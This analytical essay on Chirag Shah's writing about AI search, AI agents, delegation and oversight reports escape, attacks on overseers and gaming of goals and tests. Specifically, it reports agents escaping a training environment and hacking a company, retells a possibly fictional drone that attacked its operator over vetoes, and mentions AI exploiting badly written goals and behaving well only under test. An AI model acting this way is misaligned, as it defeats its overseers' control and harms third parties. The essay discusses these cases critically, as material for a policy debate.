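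In 2025 the Pew Research Center examined the browsing of 900 American adults. The participants clicked an ordinary result on 8% of visits to Google pages with an AI summary and on 15% of visits to pages without one. They clicked a link inside the summary on only 1% of visits. The comparison probably overstates the effect of the summaries, because Google shows them more often for questions that a few sentences can answer. The 1% figure doesn't depend on that comparison, and it suggests that most people find citations reassuring but rarely use them to check the summary.

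The citations can also be wrong. In 2025, journalists in 18 countries assessed about 3,000 answers to news questions from four AI assistants for the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC. They found a significant problem in 45% of the answers and a serious fault with sources in 31%. News is a hard test because facts change quickly, and developers have since replaced the models involved. The study also didn't include a comparison group using ordinary search, where people also misread pages and trust bad ones. It shows that adding links did not make these answers reliable, but it can't establish that people would have been better informed without the assistants.

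Many people prefer chat for some purposes. In *Panmodal Information Interaction*, Shah and White (2024) surveyed 130 Americans who had used both search engines and chatbots. For planning a holiday, 61% chose search alone. For writing a work report, 60% chose chat alone, as did 55% for having photosynthesis explained. The largest group, 41%, wanted both for learning a new skill. These results fit the claim in "Situating Search" that no single tool suits every purpose, but they also show people choosing chat for learning, where Shah and Bender feared it would do harm.

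Respondents who started with search were about as likely to switch to chat as to stay, while those who started with chat rarely switched. Shah and White attribute this partly to direct answers that remove the need to explore further. The 2022 paper gives reason to worry about this behaviour, since people may stop looking because an answer sounds complete. The survey can't show which explanation is right, because it recorded what people said they did, not whether the answers they got were correct.

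### Building with language models

The survey was part of a proposal for systems that combine search and chat. White and Shah (2025) published the final version, *Panmodal Information Interaction*, in *Communications of the ACM*. "Panmodal" means using several ways of interacting with information, separately or together. For example, a system might suggest moving from chat to search when someone needs a wider choice, or carry a task from a phone to a wall display. White and Shah still call relying only on generated answers "inadvisable", because models can invent things.

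White and Shah also edited *Information Access in the Era of Generative AI* (2025), a volume for researchers that includes criticism of the technology. In a chapter on generative AI's social consequences, Mitra, Cramer and Gurevich (2025) cite Shah and Bender's argument that presenting language models as search engines may be a category error.

These projects mostly fit the 2022 paper, since a system that helps people move between chat and search is close to what Shah and Bender wanted, a set of tools with clear hand-offs. But the panmodal proposal aims for "seamless" transitions, while the 2024 paper argues for friction. A designer could make it easy to switch tools and still make people pause before accepting an answer, though a company that competes on convenience has little reason to add the pause.

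Shah has more recently criticised the idea that people and AI collaborate. In *Oil and Water* (2025), he calls them "fundamentally incompatible as information partners", a theme he continued in a 2026 CHIIR conference paper on "epistemic incompatibility". He argues that people, unlike AI, search to resolve real uncertainty, develop their understanding over time and have something at stake. He proposes that AI be designed as infrastructure that supports human judgement and no longer be presented as a teammate. His position is consistent with his early definition of collaborative information seeking, which requires every member of the group to benefit.

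The argument about time is the weakest. Shah describes AI output as instantaneous, with no process behind it, but research agents can spend many minutes searching, reading and revising their queries. The argument about stakes is stronger, since a chatbot loses nothing if the tenant is evicted. But it shows only that AI is an unusual partner, because people can divide work with a system and check its results even if it has no stake in the outcome.

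Shah and Bender agree most closely about who should control search. In *Information Access's Changing Models from the Library of Alexandria to Google* (2022), Shah presents access to information as a public good that became commercial only recently. In *Information Access as a Public Good* (2024), Bender also looks to libraries as a model. However, the library at Alexandria mainly served scholars under royal patronage, and many eighteenth-century readers paid to borrow books from commercial libraries.

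Shah and Bender probably differ over how much to build with language models in the meantime. In *Oil and Water* Shah places Bender among the sceptics at one of "two extremes", although he says they are right that AI can't replace human expertise in fields such as nursing and teaching. Bender's 2025 book with the sociologist Alex Hanna, *The AI Con*, urges readers to resist the industry's claims. Shah designs systems around commercial models, though probably none of them meets the conditions on data, labour and energy that he and Bender set in 2024. Their paper presents those conditions as requirements for a use to be "beneficial and safe", but Shah may regard them as goals for the industry.

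## AI agents, delegation and the risks of AI

Much of Shah's writing since late 2024 concerns AI agents, which can act on a user's behalf, and who should be accountable for what they do. After answering a tenant's question about eviction, for example, an agent could contact one of the organisations it found and apply for a loan in the tenant's name, whereas a chatbot would leave the tenant to decide what to do next.

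### Tools and agents

In his summary of *Agent Nation* (2026), his book about autonomous AI, Shah writes that a tool "doesn't do anything until someone picks it up". An agent keeps acting after someone sets it up. In *Here Come Agents* (2025), Shah applies the word to older technology, such as the thermostat, which turns on the heating for someone who chose a temperature weeks ago, and the background programs that Unix computers have run for decades. He reserves the term "AI agent" for a program that also makes decisions that normally require human thought, such as those involved in driving.

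The distinction is less clear in practice, because whether a system acts or only advises depends partly on how people use it. Shah's examples in *Agent Nation* include the risk scores that courts use in sentencing. The software is a tool if the judge weighs the score and sometimes disagrees with it, but the same software in effect decides the sentence if the judge always follows the score.

### A shopping agent

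Suppose the parents going to Lisbon ask an agent to buy a folding pushchair for under $200 that will arrive before their flight. The agent searches the shops, compares the pushchairs it finds, picks one and pays with a saved card.

In *How Do You Like Them Agents?*, Shah (2025) divides agents by role. An assistant carries out tasks while the person keeps the authority to decide, a collaborator shares decisions and adds knowledge that the person lacks, and a mentor helps the person learn. He lists shopping under assistants. That category suits an agent that reorders the same nappies every month. It is a poor fit when parents ask an agent to buy a pushchair and give it only a purpose, a budget and a deadline, because the agent has to work out everything else, such as whether a lighter frame is worth another $40.

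| Step | What the parents still decide | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Searching | The purpose, budget and deadline | The agent looks only in shops that pay its developer a commission |
| Comparing | Any criteria they thought to mention | It puts price above weight, a poor choice for a city of steps |
| Choosing | Whether to approve, if it asks | It picks a model too big for the aircraft cabin |
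| Paying | Whether to cancel or return the item | It orders two |

The parents give up most of the decision when the agent compares pushchairs, before it pays for one. If it asks them to approve the payment, they can veto the purchase, but they see only the pushchair it chose and none of the 30 it ruled out. A shortlist with reasons would give them back more of the choice. Shah and Bender's objection to chatbots as search engines also applies here, and a bad answer now costs money.

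In *Here Come Agents*, Shah imagines an agent that books an overpriced ticket or a night flight that the traveller hates. He asks, "Who pays for that mistake?" but leaves the question open. A fair answer depends on what caused the mistake. The parents should bear the loss if they forgot to mention the airline's size limit. The developer should pay if the agent ignored the $200 limit, and the shop should pay if it gave the wrong weight. Responsibility is harder to assign when the agent follows every instruction and still chooses badly. The developer's terms of use will probably leave that loss with the customer.

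In an early legal case in 2024, a tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger its chatbot had misinformed about bereavement fares. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The ruling supports holding a company to what its own system tells customers, but it doesn't settle who pays when the system is acting for the customer.

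### "Agents Are Not Enough"

In *Agents Are Not Enough*, Shah and White (2024) asked why decades of work on agents had produced so few that can handle complex tasks in many settings. The magazine *Computer* published the paper in 2025.

Shah and White describe five generations of agents. Early programs such as the General Problem Solver, from the 1950s, followed fixed rules and struggled with the complexity of the real world. Expert systems held specialist knowledge, but people had to enter it by hand and it was useless outside its field. Shah and White date these systems to the 1980s, although their examples, DENDRAL and MYCIN, go back to the 1960s and 1970s. Reactive robots responded quickly to their surroundings but couldn't plan. Multi-agent systems divided a job among several programs, which then had trouble coordinating. Cognitive architectures, which modelled human memory and reasoning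 together, were slow and needed a lot of computing power.

Shah and White draw five causes of failure from this history:

- agents did not generalise from one field to another;
- their computing costs rose steeply with the complexity of the task;
- they coordinated badly with one another and with users;
- they broke down in unexpected situations;
- their designers had not resolved the ethical and safety problems.

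The paper suggests technical remedies, such as combining machine learning with symbolic reasoning, which works through explicit rules. Its main claim is that these would not be enough. People also have to gain more from an agent than they give up in time and privacy. The agent has to adapt to each user and earn trust, society has to accept machines that act for people, and developers need common standards.

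To meet these needs, Shah and White propose adding two components. A "Sim" represents one side of a user's life, with its own privacy settings. An "Assistant" has detailed knowledge of the user and brings in Sims and specialised agents as needed. For the pushchair, the Assistant might use a family-travel Sim that holds the baby's age and the budget but nothing about the parents' jobs or health. The Sim would then answer the shopping agent's questions on the parents' behalf.

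This would protect privacy better than giving every shop's agent a full profile. But the parents would also be delegating to the Sim, and if it has their preferences wrong, it can repeat the error in every purchase without their noticing. Each extra step also adds a chance of failure. If the Assistant, the Sim and the agent are each right 95% of the time, and their errors are independent, all three are right only about 86% of the time. Shah and White did not build or test the system, so the paper gives no evidence of how large these problems would be.

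Two years later, the paper's technical diagnosis has held up less well than its social one. In February 2025 Shah judged that most agents weren't ready for real use. As of late 2026, agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites an estimate that the complexity of the software tasks agents can complete doubles about every seven months, which would mean an elevenfold increase in the two years after the paper first appeared. Much of the progress came from general-purpose models with access to tools, and a single agent can now search the web, write software and buy things online. The narrow agents at the centre of Shah and White's design proved less necessary than they expected.

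Programmers have also adopted agents in large numbers without anything like a Sim. This counts against the claim in the paper's title, at least for work where people can easily test the result. A programmer can test code by running it, but the parents won't find out about the pushchair until they are in Lisbon.

The forecast about standards has held up well. Companies have agreed on common ways to connect models to outside tools, most prominently the Model Context Protocol, which Anthropic released in November 2024. As Shah and White predicted, trust in agents has not kept pace with their ability. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped from a training environment and hacked another company. The incident showed that the agents were very capable, and it gives people good reason to hesitate before letting one spend their money.

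### *Agent Nation* and the Delegation Paradox

Shah and White wrote about agents that people choose to use. *Agent Nation*, which Apress published in 2026, is mostly about systems that institutions use on people. They screen job applications, price insurance, flag benefits claims and decide which patients get a follow-up call. Shah's title refers to all of them together, which he says now work as a layer of government between institutions and the public. His argument runs roughly as follows:

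1. Automated systems already make decisions that matter a great deal to people.
2. They work too fast for human review, and the people affected often don't know that a decision took place.
3. When a system does harm, the vendor says it only built the software and the employer says it only bought it, so nobody answers to the person harmed.
4. People who are subject to a decision should be able to challenge it and get an answer.
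5. Therefore the public needs democratic oversight of these systems, including real standing to contest what they decide.

Shah mostly takes the fourth premise, a moral one, for granted, and few people would dispute it. The third is weaker, because responsibility is divided only where the law allows it. A legislature could make the employer liable for every rejection, whoever wrote the software, much as the tribunal held Air Canada liable. Since 2018, European data protection law has also let people ask for a human to reconsider some fully automated decisions. These examples support Shah's conclusion by showing that the remedy is feasible, but they also suggest that the problem is less new than his subtitle, *How Autonomous AI Is Rewriting the Rules of Society*, implies.

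UW Information School's *Professor's new book weighs costs, benefits of AI* also reports Shah's argument that people who delegate to agents give up some autonomy without noticing. Shah told the school that society shares the blame and the responsibility for a solution. He compared people's power over AI to a democracy in which "everybody gets a vote". The comparison is generous, because a job applicant can't choose which software an employer uses and a benefits claimant has no other welfare office to go to. His case for legal standing is stronger because it doesn't assume that people have this choice.

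One objection is that societies have always delegated to bodies that nobody fully oversees. Shareholders can't follow everything a large company does, and voters know little about how a central bank sets interest rates. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) quotes a description of agency as an "ancient device for getting business done". Shah accepts that agents are not new but replies that the problem is accountability rather than capability. A central banker can be dismissed or questioned by a parliament. Such threats don't affect software, but they do affect the organisation that runs it, so Shah has a better case for extending existing forms of accountability than for inventing new ones.

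Another objection is that oversight can use up the time that delegation saves. Shah calls this the "Delegation Paradox", the subject of his Fulbright project. The University of Washington describes it as a tension between the efficiency of delegating to agents and the "oversight, trust and accountability" that delegation requires.

Suppose choosing a pushchair takes the parents 60 minutes and instructing an agent takes five. The agent buys the wrong one 5% of the time, and each mistake loses them the equivalent of 200 minutes in money and trouble, or ten minutes per purchase on average. Delegating without a check saves 60 − 5 − 10 = 45 minutes. If 15 minutes of checking catches 80% of the bad purchases, the average loss falls to two minutes. But the saving also falls, to 60 − 5 − 15 − 2 = 38 minutes, so the parents do better not to check.

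Suppose a mistake with the flights wastes ten times as much time. Delegating without checking then loses the parents 45 minutes on average, while delegating and checking saves them 20. If the check took 40 minutes, they would do better to book the flights themselves. The "paradox" is therefore an ordinary trade-off, and the right amount of oversight depends on how serious a mistake would be and how hard it would be to spot.

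Deciding whether to check software's decisions becomes harder when its mistakes harm someone else. An employer that leaves out the harm to wrongly rejected applicants may save money by never checking. Shah's remedy addresses this by letting applicants force a check. It can also take less time than checking every application. Spending five minutes on each of 10,000 applications would take more than 800 hours, but if 2% of applicants appealed and each appeal took half an hour, the employer would spend 100 hours. Applicants can only appeal if they know that software rejected them, so a right to contest these decisions is of little use unless employers must also disclose them.

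Shah, who runs a company that develops agents for businesses, says people need this kind of oversight to trust the technology and that it doesn't hold the technology back. That is plausible for a firm whose customers can leave, but a benefits office has less to lose if people stop trusting it, so oversight there may have to restrict how agents are used.

### *Raising AI*

*Agent Nation* is about who should answer for an AI system's decisions, while Shah's other 2026 book, *Raising AI* (Bloomsbury Academic), is about how much freedom such systems should have. Shah told UW iSchool that *Raising AI* is the closest thing to a memoir he has written. It took him five years, and he struggled to find an ending until he compared AI with his own children. De Kai's *Raising AI* (2025) is a separate book that also treats AI as something to be raised.

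In *Chirag Shah on Raising AI*, a series of short essays for the website Rorotoko, Shah (2026) describes two camps in the debate on AI safety. One wants to contain AI through regulation, limits on chips and guardrails, and the other wants to release it widely so that many people can find the flaws. Shah has argued for both and now thinks that neither works. Comparing AI to a child, he argues that containment suits a toddler but fails as the child grows up, and that public scrutiny catches errors but "doesn't install values".

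He proposes giving AI more autonomy in three stages, which he connects to the path from narrow to general AI and to a nine-year plan:

- **Conformity**, with strict rules while the system's abilities are narrow.
- **Consultation**, with explanation and negotiation as its abilities broaden.
- **Collaboration**, or partnership, once it surpasses people in some fields.

Shah borrows his approach to AI from parents, who raise children whose values they can't program and whose behaviour they can't control forever. He says he isn't claiming that AI is conscious, has rights or is like a child internally. He also rejects the idea that this approach is an easy option, since parents have to explain themselves for years to someone who notices every inconsistency.

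To show why guardrails fail, Shah uses the story of a military drone that attacked its operator for vetoing strikes and, when its designers penalised this, destroyed the operator's communication tower instead. He acknowledges that this may have been only a thought experiment, and the US Air Force colonel who made the story famous in 2023 later said that nobody had run such a simulation. The story is therefore not evidence for Shah's general point, but researchers have recorded many real cases of AI systems exploiting badly written goals, which do support it.

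His account of the opposing camp is also too simple. In another essay in the series, Shah says that the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the DeepMind co-founder Mustafa Suleyman describe the failure accurately "and then prescribe more of what failed". The criticism is reasonable for Suleyman, who argues for containment while admitting that it has rarely worked. But Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) treats containment as a temporary aid and places more emphasis on giving an AI the right motives, which is close to what Shah wants.

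The comparison with children fails in several ways. Children inherit a capacity for attachment and sympathy that parents can build on, and nobody knows whether training gives an AI anything that works the same way. A child also grows up once, over about two decades, whereas developers replace their models within months and run many copies of each. Good behaviour in one version is weak evidence about the next. When parenting fails, police and courts limit the damage one adult can do, so the method Shah calls proven also relies on containment.

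A more serious problem is that his third stage depends on the AI's ability. AI already surpasses nearly everyone in parts of mathematics, so by his standard it would already be a partner there. But skill at mathematics doesn't show that a system is trustworthy, and agents that can escape a training environment seem to need stricter rules because of that ability. A plan based on evidence of good behaviour would avoid this problem, although a capable system might behave well only while being tested.

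The last stage is also hard to reconcile with *Oil and Water*, in which Shah argued a year earlier that AI should be infrastructure, not a teammate. He could reply that he was writing about today's systems, but greater ability alone would not change one of his reasons, that AI has nothing at stake.

Shah was using the label "AI pragmatist" by June 2025, when he wrote that people should build agents if they solve a problem responsibly, but also consider that an agent may be the wrong solution. In *Agent Nation* he adds that both the "doomers" and the "boosters" overlook ordinary systems such as those that approve permits. The label fits the questions he gets from judges, the Federal Aviation Administration and defence agencies. He says they almost never ask whether AI will take over and instead want to know when to trust a system and when to override it. But pragmatism doesn't settle how dangerous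 the most advanced models are, so two pragmatists could disagree completely about whether to stop building them.

### Statements on AI risk

On 6 June 2023 Shah took part in a public discussion in the Seattle area called "AI Anxiety". A week earlier, the Center for AI Safety had published a statement, signed by many AI experts, that called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. Bray (2023) reported in *Experts From the University of Washington Say Fear Surrounding AI Technology Is Misplaced* that the panellists thought people should focus on the harm AI was already doing. The article quotes the law professor Ryan Calo, who called talk of extinction a distraction, and the computer scientist Aylin Caliskan, who spoke about discrimination. It doesn't quote Shah, so it is only indirect evidence of his views.

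In September 2026, the university asked Shah and four other researchers how alarming they found that summer's hacks by AI agents. In UW News' *Q&A* (2026), Shah says he half agrees with Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist and prominent critic of the industry, that the big laboratories are creating a scare to distract people from existing harms. He also agrees with Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, about the security threats from the most advanced models. He sees no contradiction between these views, and says the security problems "could be more devastating" and might leave no time to fix or reverse the damage.

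The other four were also concerned. Franziska Roesner, who works on computer security, blamed complex systems that companies run without standard safeguards and auditing. Calo wondered whether the timing of the announcements served the companies, but still found the behaviour concerning. Noah Smith, the university's vice provost for AI, said the risk depends on the agents' access and safeguards, and cited Anthropic's own analysis in support. Caliskan said people should expect unforeseen exploits whenever such systems can interact with others. Shah went further than Roesner, Calo or Smith by raising the possibility of irreversible harm.

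Shah's view has probably shifted slightly. In 2023 he sat on a panel that reportedly considered fear of extinction misplaced, and in 2026 he warned of devastating and irreversible harm. But in 2026 he was answering a question about hacking, and he endorsed Hinton's warnings about security without mentioning Hinton's fear that AI could wipe out humanity. In the same month he said *Agent Nation* was not "another book about the coming AI apocalypse". Calo's two statements show a similar change, which suggests that both men were responding to the hacks more than changing their general outlook.

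The warning about irreversible harm also creates a problem for Shah's position on regulation. He doubts that guardrails on the models can work for long, and favours rules about who may contest a decision and who must answer for it. Those rules suit a rejected job application, which an employer can reconsider. They help much less when an agent breaks into a hospital's computers, because an appeal comes too late. The limits on access that Smith discussed and the auditing that Roesner found missing are more useful in that case, and both are forms of containment.
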